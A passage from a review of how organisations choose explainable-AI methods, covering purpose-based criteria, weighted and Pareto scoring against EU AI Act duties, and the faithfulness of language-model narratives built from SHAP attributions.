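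Hashemi and colleagues partly explain this by separating a method's "ability" to do a task from its "superiority" at it. They say LIME and partial dependence plots can both help with debugging, but which is better depends on the application, data, model and user. This comes close to conceding that each use case needs its own analysis. Yet the abstract of the journal version, also called *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the outcome as a strategy for selecting "the optimal XAI method".

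The user studies in their review suggest that a more detailed table would be hard to fill in. In one study with German credit data, non-experts found LIME simpler and more intuitive than SHAP. In another, on credit scoring in Sweden, users trusted SHAP more than LIME or counterfactuals and found it the most useful. Even within credit, the better method seems to depend on whether the bank cares more about simplicity or trust.

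### Do priorities follow the purpose?

The best evidence that purposes matter systematically comes from a survey by Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*. In it, 35 experts on explainable AI rated how important 12 criteria, such as faithfulness, stability and personalization, were for an explanation. Each expert considered one of five applications (investment, lending, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending) and rated all the criteria separately for up to six purposes: improving a model, assessing what it can do, supporting a decision, adjusting how a system behaves, learning about a field and auditing.

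The survey supports the idea that explanation needs depend on purpose. Experts each rated the criteria for several purposes, and the relative importance of the criteria varied with purpose (p = 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 4% of the time). There was no detectable difference between applications, such as lending and medicine (p = 0.371), and the effect of purpose did not detectably vary with application.

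The experts' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, show what changed.

| Criterion | Improving a model | Supporting a decision | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
| Interactivity | 3.33 | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| Actionability | 3.48 | 3.91 | 3.06 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.94 | 3.97 | 3.49 |

Completeness varied the most in importance across purposes. Here it means covering everything the model uses or helping people understand many of its outputs. It ranked third for auditing and last of the 12 criteria for supporting a decision. One expert explained that completeness matters for understanding a whole system, whereas someone making a decision mainly needs to know how certain the model's output is. Faithfulness scored above 4 for every purpose, so its priority depended little on purpose.

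Liao and colleagues also surveyed 32 end users, recruited online from people with financial assets. After passing a short training exercise on the criteria, the end users rated them for an investment tool under five purposes, which excluded model improvement. End users and experts did not differ detectably in how purpose affected their priorities, but end users cared more about some criteria overall, especially personalization. When the purpose was adjusting how a system behaves, end users rated personalization 4.09 and experts rated it 2.94. If experts alone write a general table, they could therefore undervalue some things that recipients want.

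The finding about applications is weaker than it looks. Each application had about seven experts, too few to rule out quite large differences. Liao and colleagues also chose five high-stakes decision-support tools, so the survey doesn't show whether priorities would stay the same for a chatbot or a film recommender. And a shared ranking of criteria might still lead to different methods, if a method is faithful to one bank's model but not to another's.

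The key F statistic also doesn't match its p-value. The paper reports F = 3.351 both for the overall effect of purpose and for the interaction between purpose and criterion. F compares the variation a factor accounts for with the variation left over. For an interaction with this many combinations, an F of 3.351 would give a p-value far below 0.001, while the reported p = 0.038 corresponds to an F of about 1.4. One of the two numbers is probably a copying error. The interaction passes the usual 5% threshold either way, but its strength is uncertain.

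These are also opinions about imagined tasks, and they don't show whether an explanation that meets the criteria improves anyone's decisions. Still, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) also treats usage context as one of the most crucial considerations when researchers choose which properties to evaluate. Purpose seems a sensible place to start, and better supported than job title. It helps set priorities among criteria. To choose a method from these priorities, Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights in a numerical score.

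### Needs that depend on other needs

Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026) argue in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* that many needs can't be traded off against each other, because some depend on others. Accountability and trust are "downstream" of more basic needs such as faithfulness. An organisation can't hold anyone accountable using explanations that misdescribe the model, however clear they are. A weighted score doesn't capture this dependence, because it lets a very clear explanation make up for being somewhat unfaithful.

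In their procedure, experts first choose one or two downstream needs for a particular setting and draw a graph of what each depends on. They then check whether current techniques can meet each need in the graph. To count as fully workable, a need must have a clear definition, a formal statement, an algorithm that can meet it and a way to measure success. Finally, the experts turn the gaps into narrow tasks.

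One of the two cases concerns people who oversee an AI system to prevent harm. The downstream needs are responsibility and performance. To be responsible, an overseer must know enough about the situation, be able to change the outcome, have self-control and act with suitable intentions. Explanations must therefore be understandable, fit the context and arrive in time for the overseer to act on them. The graph traces these needs back to more basic ones, such as monitoring the system and getting events in the right order.

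The second step shows that researchers are much closer to meeting some basic needs than others. They can already test faithfulness by altering inputs and monitor a system by detecting anomalies. Keeping explanations true to the order of events has a formal definition, but it requires causal reasoning that most explanation methods lack. "Understandable" and "effective" are not yet defined precisely enough to test. Techniques for different needs may also conflict. Most of the needs in the graph rely on feature attribution, whereas explanations built from concepts that people recognise support action more naturally.

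Zhang and colleagues derive six tasks from these gaps. These include building explanation methods that preserve temporal and causal order, using psychological studies to find measurable criteria for effective explanations, and making attribution and concept-based methods work together.

Tasks like these are much easier to work on than "make the system accountable". But they are research tasks, and an organisation that has to choose a method this month can't wait for the results. For that organisation, the graph is more useful as a warning that choosing a different method from a table won't help if a need depends on something no current method provides.

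Zhang and colleagues say that the dependencies in their graph are interpretations and that other experts might draw them differently. At least one is doubtful. They make the robustness of the AI system depend on the robustness of the explanation method, but a model can withstand bad inputs whether or not anyone explains it well. The link makes more sense if it means that overseers need reliable explanations to find out whether the model is robust. Some of the same needs also have a different role in their second case, on legal audits. Resilience protects people from harm in the oversight case, but in the audit the auditor has to establish it. Each setting therefore needs its own graph, even though the procedure for making one may be general.

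### From a family to a finished explanation

The question guide is the only one of these mappings with a detailed account of a team using it. In 2020, an IBM team was working with a large hospital on a model that predicted patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospital admission. Liao and colleagues joined the team and tried their four-step process: collecting questions, sorting and ranking them, matching them to methods, then designing and revising the explanations.

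Nine doctors and research nurses supplied 54 questions. All nine asked why the model gave a patient a certain risk, and six asked how to reduce it. Five wanted to know about the training data and four about the model's performance. They were also asked for the reasons behind their questions, which did not correspond neatly to the categories. Some who asked "Why?" wanted to understand the patient better, while others wanted to decide what to do next or whether to rely on the prediction.

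For "Why?", the guide suggested LIME and SHAP, among others. The team agreed to show which features contributed to a patient's risk, but used a different feature-importance method so they could reuse code from an earlier project. For "How to be that?", the team followed the guide and chose CEM. When clinicians asked about performance, they mostly wanted to know when the model might fail, so the team showed the uncertainty of each prediction instead of the standard accuracy figures in the guide.

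The first CEM design listed the features that would most reduce the predicted risk if they changed. These included a past visit to the emergency department and a history of mood disorders, which doctors cannot change. The explanation was therefore of little use for deciding what to do, even though the team had used a recognised method from the right family.

Engineers then changed CEM's settings so that it could not suggest changes to features they considered fixed. That removed the impossible advice but did not tell doctors how to act on the rest. With help from healthcare experts, the team linked common risk factors to practical steps. "Pneumonia risk" led to information about a vaccine and a way to order it, and "smoking" led to programmes for quitting.

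The guide had narrowed a large field to a few families of methods. The team still had to choose a method, restrict its suggestions and design the presentation, all of which required knowledge of the hospital, its patients or the team's software. Similarly, once the bank knows that the refused applicant is asking "How to be that?", it still has to pick a search method, set the method's limits for this applicant and decide whether to offer one route to approval or several.

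## Choosing methods by scores and optimisation

The question guide led the hospital team to families of methods, and people then chose within each family by judgement. A numerical score could take over that last step. Someone rates each explanation method on properties such as fidelity and sparsity, the recipient's needs determine how much each property counts, and the organisation picks the method with the highest total:

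Total for method m = w₁s₁(m) + w₂s₂(m) + … + wₖsₖ(m)

Here sᵢ(m) is the method's score on property i, and wᵢ is the weight of that property for this recipient.

Weighted scoring is a serious answer to the doubts about a general mapping because the weights represent the context, so one formula can serve both a hurried applicant and a patient auditor. It still produces a choice when each method is better than the others at something, a case the compatibility checks could not settle. Researchers would score each method once and any organisation could reuse the scores, much as Vermeire and colleagues intended for method cards. People who dislike the result can also look for the score or weight they disagree with.

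The approach is most attractive when a need comes from a law. A bank then doesn't have to interview anyone to find out what matters, and every bank under that law has the same requirements.

### Ten methods and three sets of legal duties

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul apply this idea to the European Union's main law on AI in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They score the ten methods that appear in at least ten of their 30 surveys: SHAP, LIME, Anchors, CEM, DiCE, partial dependence plots, surrogate decision trees, ICE, RuleFit and RuleSHAP. ICE draws a separate curve for each case, where a partial dependence plot draws an average. RuleFit combines many decision trees into a list of weighted rules, and RuleSHAP uses SHAP to make those rules more faithful.

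Each method gets a score from 1 (property absent) to 5 (fully present) on seven properties in three categories. The faithfulness properties are omitting features that had no influence ("no false positives"), including every feature that did ("no false negatives"), and completeness. Robustness covers stability and resistance to deliberate manipulation. Complexity covers sparsity and level of detail.

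Lognoul, a legal scholar, worked out which properties the AI Act's provisions call for. Article 11 and Annex IV cover technical documentation, Articles 13 and 14 cover instructions and human oversight, and Article 86 covers explanations for people affected by a decision. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. The rules for high-risk systems of this kind apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

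A property has a legal-strength factor of 1 if it is mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if the provision only partly requires it. Before scoring, a filter removes methods of the wrong scope or stage. Article 86 concerns a single past decision, so the filter removes partial dependence plots. It removes LIME, Anchors, CEM and DiCE for the technical documentation, which has to describe the whole model in advance.

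For each remaining method, the calculation divides the scores by 5 and averages them within each category, weighted by legal strength. It then takes the unweighted average of the results for the required categories.

On this reading, Article 86 requires no false positives, no false negatives, stability and sparsity. It partly requires resistance to manipulation and doesn't require completeness or detail. SHAP scores 5 on both faithfulness properties, so its faithfulness score is 1.00. It scores 4 on both robustness properties, so its robustness score is (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.80. It scores 3 on sparsity, so its complexity score is 0.60. These three scores average 0.80.

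Anchors scores 0.70 for faithfulness and the maximum of 1.00 for complexity. Its robustness score is only (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33, because its search is partly random. The average of the three scores is 0.68.

| Method | No false positives | No false negatives | Stability | Resists manipulation | Sparsity | Article 86 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
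| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

The published ranking stops at third place, where it lists only RuleSHAP. Applying the formula to the other scores shows that CEM and DiCE, the two methods that could show a refused applicant what to change, tie exactly with RuleSHAP.

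SHAP also comes first for the other two sets of provisions, with 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14 and 0.76 for the technical documentation.

### How much depends on the weights

The plain average treats faithfulness, robustness and complexity as equally important. Suppose a bank's customers mostly read refusal letters on their phones, so the bank counts the complexity score double to favour brevity. SHAP then averages (1.00 + 0.80 + 2 × 0.60) / 4 = 0.75 and Anchors averages (0.70 + 0.33 + 2 × 1.00) / 4 = 0.76, which makes Anchors the better choice. This weighting is not in the paper, although Sovrano and colleagues mention that a weighted average could replace the plain one.

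The paper's sensitivity test varied the legal-strength factors by up to 0.2 in either direction, and the ranking didn't change. But those factors only divide up the marks within a category. The test kept the three categories equally weighted and didn't vary the scores from 1 to 5. The paper's reading of Article 86 doesn't establish how much brevity should count compared with faithfulness, so the weight that decides between SHAP and Anchors is a judgement.

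Averaging also lets Anchors rank second despite having the lowest possible score for stability, which the same analysis lists as mandatory. A lawyer might expect a method that lacks a mandatory property to be ineligible. If a method needed at least a 3 on every mandatory property, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would qualify for Article 86. Requiring a minimum score is closer to the compatibility checks than averaging is, and it makes SHAP's lead look more secure.

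### Where the scores come from

Sovrano and colleagues had no common measurements for all ten methods, so they relied on published strengths and weaknesses. They asked ChatGPT for initial scores, then checked these against the literature and settled disagreements by rereading it. They changed every score ChatGPT had proposed. Because they scored the methods relative to one another, placing SHAP above LIME for example, a score of 4 has no meaning outside this group of ten.

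Some of the scores also combine properties that an organisation would want to assess separately. The paper defines stability as giving similar explanations for similar inputs, but it gives DiCE a score of 1 because DiCE's counterfactuals change from run to run. A bank can largely prevent that by fixing the search's random seed, but it would still have to check whether similar applicants get similar advice. If they did, and DiCE's stability score were raised to 4, its total would rise from 0.67 to 0.80, equal to SHAP's.

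SHAP's perfect marks for faithfulness apply to exact Shapley values, as the paper points out. The bank with the bought-in model would probably have to approximate them, which can make SHAP less faithful. Mathematical limits on what attribution methods can reveal are another reason to be cautious about a score of 5.

The biggest omission is that none of the seven properties behind the total of 0.80 measures whether an explanation helps people use their other rights, such as contesting a decision. The paper describes Article 86 as enabling them to do this. SHAP might help quite a lot, because an applicant who learns that a missed payment lowered their score by three points can check whether the payment was really missed. Someone who wants to know what would have led to approval would probably get more from DiCE.

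Sovrano and colleagues say their totals indicate promise but do not prove compliance, and they plan to test them with legal and technical experts in real deployments. They also suggest presenting results as counterfactuals or rules to audiences who need something simple, with SHAP as the main evidence behind them.

### Scoring for several recipients at once

A bank that has to satisfy customers, auditors and developers could score each kind of explanation separately for each group. In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) do this for a system that blocks suspicious card payments. They rate five kinds of explanation from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combine the ratings into three scores. The compliance score is 60% auditability and 40% traceability, the user score is 60% comprehensibility and 40% actionability, and the developer score is mostly fidelity and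 ease of debugging.

Multipliers adjust the scores for context. Because the system blocks payments without asking a person first, the compliance score goes up by 15% and the user score by 10%, each capped at 5. The overall score weights compliance and users at 40% each and developers at 20%.

| Method | Compliance | User | Developer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule extraction | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 | 3.90 |
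| SHAP | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.70 | 3.82 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| LIME | 2.76 | 4.40 | 3.50 | 3.56 |
| Similar past cases | 2.30 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.52 |

The overall scores are close, and SHAP ranks above counterfactuals only because of the ceiling. Without the multipliers, counterfactuals would lead by 3.66 to 3.50. The extra 10% for users raises SHAP's user score from 3.00 to 3.30 but cannot raise the counterfactuals' user score, which is already at the maximum. An adjustment meant to give users' needs more influence therefore helps the method that serves users less well. With the multipliers but no ceiling, counterfactuals would lead by 4.00 to 3.82.

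Rule extraction, a surrogate for the whole model, has the highest overall score but can't run within the 200 milliseconds available for each payment. Mestre and colleagues had to exclude it from the live system separately, and they suggest adding a yes-or-no check for such limits.

They recommend three methods rather than one. They would run SHAP on every payment, generate counterfactuals when a customer disputes a blocked payment or an analyst reviews one, and extract rules once a week for auditors. A customer might learn from a counterfactual that the payment would have gone through if it had been smaller and the shop had been in the customer's own country. The plan is sensible, and one could reach most of it by asking what each group wants to know and how soon.

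Mestre and colleagues had reached much the same recommendation for a system that predicts which employees will leave, and they regard the agreement as early evidence that their framework generalises. This evidence is weak because, by their own account, both studies use the same ratings, weights and multipliers, so similar results are to be expected whether or not the numbers are right. They acknowledge that the weights are provisional and have not yet been tested with fraud analysts or compliance officers. The fraud system is a representative example, not an actual deployment.

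The two sets of ratings also disagree about LIME. Mestre and colleagues give it 4 out of 5 for fidelity, one point below SHAP. Sovrano and colleagues give it 2 on all three of their faithfulness properties, and give SHAP 5 on two of the three. The scales are not identical, but an organisation using Mestre and colleagues' scores would rate LIME much higher than one using Sovrano and colleagues' scores.

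### Measuring methods on the organisation's own model

*Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) introduces AutoXAI, a program that tests explanation methods on the model to be explained instead of rating them from the literature. The user picks a question from Liao and colleagues' question bank, chooses a type of explanation and sets a weight for each property. The program finds compatible methods, tries them with many settings, measures the results and ranks them by weighted total.

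In one demonstration, an imaginary doctor, Bob, wants to know which features influence a model's prediction of how a patient's diabetes will progress. Bob and a data scientist give fidelity a weight of 2, stability 1 and brevity 0.5. To measure fidelity, AutoXAI alters the patient's data slightly and checks how well the attributions predict the change in the model's output. To measure stability, it searches near the patient's data for the point where the explanation changes most relative to the change in the data.

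On this dataset of 442 patients, LIME beat SHAP at every length that Cugny and colleagues report. The best LIME explanation had a total of 1.02 and the best SHAP explanation −0.29 (the totals are relative, so they can be negative). On another diabetes dataset, with a different model, the two methods were much closer. LIME scored higher for explanations with one or three features, and SHAP for those with five. Sovrano and colleagues' fixed scores, which put SHAP far above LIME for both faithfulness and stability, would have favoured the wrong method in the first case, at least by these measures. The program used an approximate version of SHAP, which may account for part of the difference.

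The ranking is still very sensitive to the weights. On the first dataset, a LIME explanation with one feature ranked ahead of a more faithful one with three, by 1.023 to 1.019. Recalculating the totals shows that the two swap places if the weight for brevity is lowered from 0.5 to below about 0.48. No doctor could say which of those weights matches their preference, but the choice determines whether Bob sees one reason or three.

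Cugny and colleagues are aware of the problem and advise users to look at explanations of several lengths before choosing. They warn that a very short one can hide a bias in the model. Their program is therefore better suited to producing a good shortlist than to replacing the recipient's judgement. They had not yet tried it with real users.

Local measurement can at least be quick. On a laptop, measuring LIME's stability took 488 seconds, and shortcuts such as stopping once the result had settled reduced this to about one second with only a small change in the score. But it requires the data, the model and a suitable measure for every property that matters, and AutoXAI has no measure of a doctor's ability to act on an explanation.

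Other researchers use weights to merge explanations instead of choosing between them. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine feature rankings from several methods, giving more weight to methods that do well on complexity, faithfulness and stability. Of the ways of combining them that they compared, a weighted sum and TOPSIS, a standard technique that favours options close to an ideal one, worked best. Merging may reduce the effect of individual methods' quirks, but someone still has to decide how much each of the three qualities matters.

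### Discarding what another method beats

Pareto selection can narrow the options without assigning weights to the criteria. It discards an option if another is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto set, where switching to an option that is better on one criterion means accepting a worse result on another.

In the Article 86 scores, for example, SHAP beats RuleSHAP on faithfulness and robustness and equals it on complexity, so RuleSHAP drops out, even though it ranked third. LIME also drops out, but Anchors, CEM and DiCE stay because each is sparser than SHAP. Nobody has had to decide how much sparsity matters, but the bank still has four methods to choose from.

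Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, apply Pareto selection to a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions and is meant to run on a small, low-power chip. All the explanations are heatmaps marking the areas of the image that contributed to the classification. The basic method is class activation mapping (CAM), and most of the others simplify its heatmap, for instance by lowering the resolution or keeping only the strongest areas. The methods and their different settings give 67 configurations.

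The procedure begins with three stakeholder profiles. "Clinical" puts most weight on fidelity and stability, "TinyML" on low resource use, and "Balanced" gives all three about the same weight. A language model reads a description of each profile and proposes up to five methods, and fixed rules then remove any that the chip couldn't run. The language model's proposals limit the final choice, because a method it leaves out can't be chosen later.

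To test fidelity, the researchers blurred the areas that a heatmap marked as important and recorded how quickly the model's confidence in its original answer fell. They also did the reverse, starting from a blurred image and restoring those areas. To test stability, they shifted each image by a few pixels, added a little noise and compared the heatmaps. They estimated computational load from running time and memory.

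Pareto selection kept 12 of the 45 eligible configurations for the Clinical profile, 13 of 45 for Balanced and 16 of 55 for TinyML. Plain CAM was the top choice for all three profiles because it had the highest fidelity (0.9397) and needed the least computing resources. Its stability was about 0.82.

The rules for the final choice more or less guaranteed that CAM would lead for all three profiles, so the result doesn't show that CAM suits everyone or that the profiles hardly matter. For the Clinical profile, the language model had to pick the most faithful configuration in the Pareto set, and for the other two it had to include the most faithful one at the lowest cost. The language model could see a ranking based on each profile's weights, but the weights couldn't change the leading choice. For the Clinical profile, they would probably have favoured a different heatmap, since the published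 figures give CAM a weighted total of 0.60 and a version that keeps only the strongest areas about 0.61.

Pareto selection can keep an uninformative explanation. One member of each Pareto set has a perfect stability score of 1.000 but a fidelity of 0.0502, close to the worst of all 67. Its settings shrink the heatmap to a single cell and stretch that cell over the whole image, so the heatmap is the same everywhere. It can't change when the image does, and a doctor can't learn anything about the lesion from it. Pareto selection keeps it because no option can beat a perfect stability score. Dehghani and colleagues point this out and conclude that belonging to the Pareto set doesn't make an explanation good.

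A minimum for fidelity would solve this problem. The final rules require a fidelity of at least 0.70 for the second choice in two of the profiles, but choosing 0.70 is as much a judgement as choosing a weight.

No clinician judged the heatmaps, and the researchers didn't compare them with the outlines of the lesions. Their framework ends with a review by medical experts, which they left for future work. They devised the three profiles themselves rather than drawing them from interviews with clinicians or patients. The model classified only about 67% of the test images correctly, so a doctor may also have needed to know when to distrust it, which a faithful heatmap doesn't necessarily show. Because every option was a heatmap, the procedure could not have found whether a patient would prefer to see similar lesions with known diagnoses.

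### Six criteria without a total

It is possible to keep the idea of a systematic choice and give up the final number. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2025, reduce an earlier list of 17 properties to six:

- faithfulness to the model
- robustness to small changes in the input
- intuitiveness for people without expertise
- verifiability, or how well an expert can compare the explanation with existing knowledge
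- actionability, or whether it suggests how to change the model or its output
- scalability to larger models.

A flowchart shows which of the six to prioritise. One side starts from the type of application and its main impact, such as surveillance or access to rights and resources, and the other from the recipient and purpose of the explanation. Every path includes faithfulness because Krutský and colleagues consider an unfaithful explanation useless at best.

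Their example is a school considering a camera system to detect cheating in exams. Because the system monitors students, its explanations should be intuitive enough for them to understand decisions about them. The school also wants to compare the system's decisions with its own experience of cheating, so the explanations should be robust and verifiable. If the system is a neural network that works directly on the video, the school may be limited to heatmaps and should look for a robust one. If the school can still influence the design, it might prefer a model that first extracts facial features, so that counterfactuals could refer to them.

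For the refused loan applicant, the path through access to resources gives verifiability and actionability, and the wish to change the decision adds intuitiveness. Actionability, which Sovrano and colleagues don't score, is thus on both sides of the chart. Including it seems right for this applicant, but the application side of the chart is the same for every recipient, so actionability also stays on the list for an auditor at the same bank. An auditor checking the model against the law has little use for advice on how to get a loan.

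The chart doesn't rate any explanation methods, so the bank would have to find out for itself which ones are actionable or easy to verify. Krutský and colleagues suggest choosing the technically feasible method that satisfies the largest number of the selected criteria, which gives every criterion the same weight. A method that is faithful, intuitive and verifiable would tie with one that is faithful, intuitive and actionable, though the applicant would learn what to do only from the second.

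## Producing one body of evidence and rewording it for each recipient

The scoring schemes all assume that different recipients may need different methods. An organisation could instead run one method, store the results and change only how it presents them. An applicant, a loan officer and an auditor would then read three texts about the same attributions. If this works, the matching problem becomes much smaller, because the organisation needs only one good method and a way of writing for each audience. Language models have made that writing easier.

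Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, gives the idea a theoretical basis by separating "sense-reading" from "sense-giving". In sense-reading, an analyst works out what the evidence about a system means. In sense-giving, the analyst selects some of it to convey to someone else, who interprets it using their own background knowledge and may understand it differently.

Adding text to an explanation seems to affect how people respond to it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts from methods such as SHAP and LIME, both with and without text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings rose most among people who rarely used explanation tools.

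The experiment did not measure whether participants understood more, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that logical-sounding text can create an illusion of understanding. The texts also added information that was not in the charts. The prompt asked for any relevant accuracy improvements, and the text beside a heatmap of a circuit board reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Some of the added trust may have come from this favorable new information.

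### Three texts from one set of attributions

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes XstrAI, a system that explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists. For each case, it creates an "ExplanationCard" containing the model's output, the person's feature values, the SHAP attributions and restrictions on what the text may claim. This evidence is the same for all three audiences.

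Three agents, each a language model with its own instructions, then produce the text. The Framer plans the order of the features, the tone, the level of detail and any cautions. The Narrator writes from the card and the plan. The Reviewer checks that the text:

- invents nothing that isn't on the card
- preserves the direction and relative size of the SHAP values
- describes the model's behaviour, not a diagnosis or a cause
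- gives no medical or lifestyle advice
- suits its audience.

The Reviewer can send a draft back up to two times. In one stroke case, it rejected a text for a patient that listed all the top features as reasons for a positive prediction, even though two of them had pushed the output toward a negative one.

The audience profiles mostly concern style. Clinicians get more medical detail, patients get readable, non-alarming text, and data scientists get explicit rankings and magnitudes. Each profile describes a whole group, so it can't account for a patient who wants something SHAP doesn't provide.

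Musicco and colleagues compared XstrAI with 11 other configurations, including a single prompt that only named the audience. Three language models that had not written any of the texts acted as judges. They matched every XstrAI text to its intended audience across 208 cases. They ranked XstrAI first for patients and clinicians, with an estimated 84% and 85% chance of beating the runner-up. For data scientists it came third, behind two versions of the single prompt. The judges agreed closely about the patient texts but not about the clinician texts. Agreement on the clinician texts was only 0.34 for diabetes and 0.45 for stroke, where 1 is perfect, so XstrAI's first place for clinicians is less secure than it looks.

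To check faithfulness, another language model extracted each text's claims about the features, and Musicco and colleagues compared these with the card.

| Text | Agreement on direction | Agreement on order |
|---|---|---|
| XstrAI for clinicians | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| XstrAI for data scientists | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| XstrAI for patients | 0.698 | 0.789 |
| Single prompt for patients (Qwen) | 0.992 | 0.961 |
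| Single prompt for patients (Gemma) | 0.991 | 0.891 |

The patient texts differ partly by design. They leave out feature values and move factors a patient could change, such as body mass index, up by an average of 0.62 places. The low agreement on direction is harder to justify, since a single prompt preserved direction almost perfectly. Some of those texts may have been vague about direction rather than wrong, because this kind of scoring also appears to penalise omissions. Even so, the patient texts matched the SHAP values least well, and patients are the readers least able to check those values.

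Fifteen people, five for each audience, also rated XstrAI's texts. They didn't rate the competing texts, so the evidence for XstrAI's advantage comes from the language models' rankings. The five lay readers gave the patient texts 4.2 out of 5 for understandability but 3.5 for usefulness and 3.0 for trust. Modest trust may be appropriate here, because the diabetes model was right only 68% of the time.

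### Errors that language models add

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, measured how often such texts contain errors. They had a language model from DeepSeek turn 100 SHAP tables into short narratives covering the four most important features. Thirty-one narratives misreported the rank, direction or value of at least one feature. This count probably overstates the model's usual error rate, because He and Martens kept the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement. The rate also varied by subject, with errors in only three of the 20 narratives about credit.

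Some of the errors occurred because the language model followed common sense instead of the SHAP table. In one case, the table showed that a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrative described it as a disadvantage. An error like this could mislead an auditor badly, because a strange attribution may be the first sign of a fault. If a bank's model had learned to raise applicants' scores for missed payments, a language model might describe those payments as lowering the score and hide the problem.

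Automatic checking removes many of these errors. He and Martens had a language model extract the claims from each narrative, compared them with the SHAP table using a simple program, and returned any mismatches for revision. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of narratives flagged as unfaithful fell from 30 to 3. But when they added an agent to make the text flow better, 25 or 28 narratives still had errors at the end, depending on the version. That agent sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which changed their order, or reversing an effect so it made more sense.

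Another option is to avoid language models. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) describes a method for image models that inserts its results into fixed sentence templates. The templates can't reverse an effect to suit common sense, though someone would have to write new ones for each audience. Text produced without a language model might also meet readers' needs less well. In *NEURON* (2026), language-model narratives for clinicians scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, against 0.558 for raw SHAP output. The narratives covered 94% of the SHAP attribution, but coverage alone doesn't show that they got each factor's direction right.

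Comparing a text with a SHAP table also can't show whether the table describes the model correctly. If the SHAP values are a poor approximation, the texts for the applicant, the loan officer and the auditor will all repeat the same mistake and appear to confirm one another.

### What rewording can't supply

For the refused loan applicant, the attributions were −2 for income, −1 for debts and −3 for the missed payment. A language model could put these into plain words, translate them or shorten them to one sentence, but the result still wouldn't show the applicant whether clearing the debts would lead to approval.

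Suppose a second bank uses the same formula but treats any debt below 10,000 euros as 10,000. The applicant still scores 3, the average applicant still scores 9, and the three attributions are the same as before. Clearing the debts still leads to approval at the first bank, but at the second it raises the score only to 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, and the bank refuses again. A writer who has only the scores, feature values and attributions can't tell the two banks apart, and so can't know whether clearing the debts would lead to approval.

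Someone has to run the model on a changed application to find the missing answer. XstrAI's ban on advice is sensible when the only evidence is SHAP values, but it leaves this applicant without an answer. Moving changeable features to the top doesn't help much either, because it suggests that changing them would make a difference without any evidence of how much.

To tell unsuitable wording from missing information, one can imagine an expert who understands the stored evidence perfectly. If the expert could answer the recipient's question from it, rewording may be enough. Otherwise, the organisation has to compute or collect something else. For a bank that has stored only the attributions for one refusal, the results would look like this:

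| What the recipient needs | Is rewording enough? | What the bank must add |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation without technical terms | Yes | Nothing |
| The main factors in a few seconds | Yes | Nothing |
| The same explanation in another language | Yes | Nothing |
| A way to get approved | No | A counterfactual the applicant can act on |
| Similar past cases | No | Cases the bank is allowed to show |
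| How the model treats applicants in general | No | A global explanation, or attributions for many applicants |
| How likely the model is to be wrong | No | A measure of uncertainty |

Rewording can adapt an explanation's language, length and technical level, which is valuable because many practitioners struggle to communicate with non-technical people. But it can't turn an attribution into an answer to a different question.

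The bank could store attributions, counterfactuals and a global explanation from the start. That would serve more recipients, but someone would still have to decide what to compute and what to show each person, which is much of the original matching problem. In Zhong's framework, the recipient's question and context guide the whole procedure, including how evidence is gathered.

### A maintained theory of the model

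*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a richer store of evidence that an organisation maintains for as long as it uses a model. The paper's example is a model that predicts whether abalone, a kind of shellfish, have reached a target age. Its developers want to know which measurements matter, and farm staff ask why a batch isn't ready. Auditors check whether the model treats different groups of abalone consistently, and wholesalers want the price justified. If the organisation runs a separate analysis for each question, it may repeat work or give people incompatible accounts of the same model.

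The proposal draws on constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory must fit everything observed but need not truly describe what lies behind it. A "theory" of a model has five parts: a record of observed inputs and outputs, a specified type of readable surrogate, procedures for building and updating it, the current surrogate, and documentation. The surrogate must agree with the model on every recorded case, whereas an ordinary surrogate is allowed some errors. Recipients get answers through "interfaces", procedures that query the theory and present the result in a suitable form.

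In the prototype, LIME selects at most three important features for each case, and the surrogate is a set of rules about ranges of those features. When a new case fits no rule, the program tries to widen an existing range and adds a new rule if that fails. If two cases look identical on the selected features but the model classifies them differently, the program allows one more feature and rebuilds the surrogate from all the stored cases.

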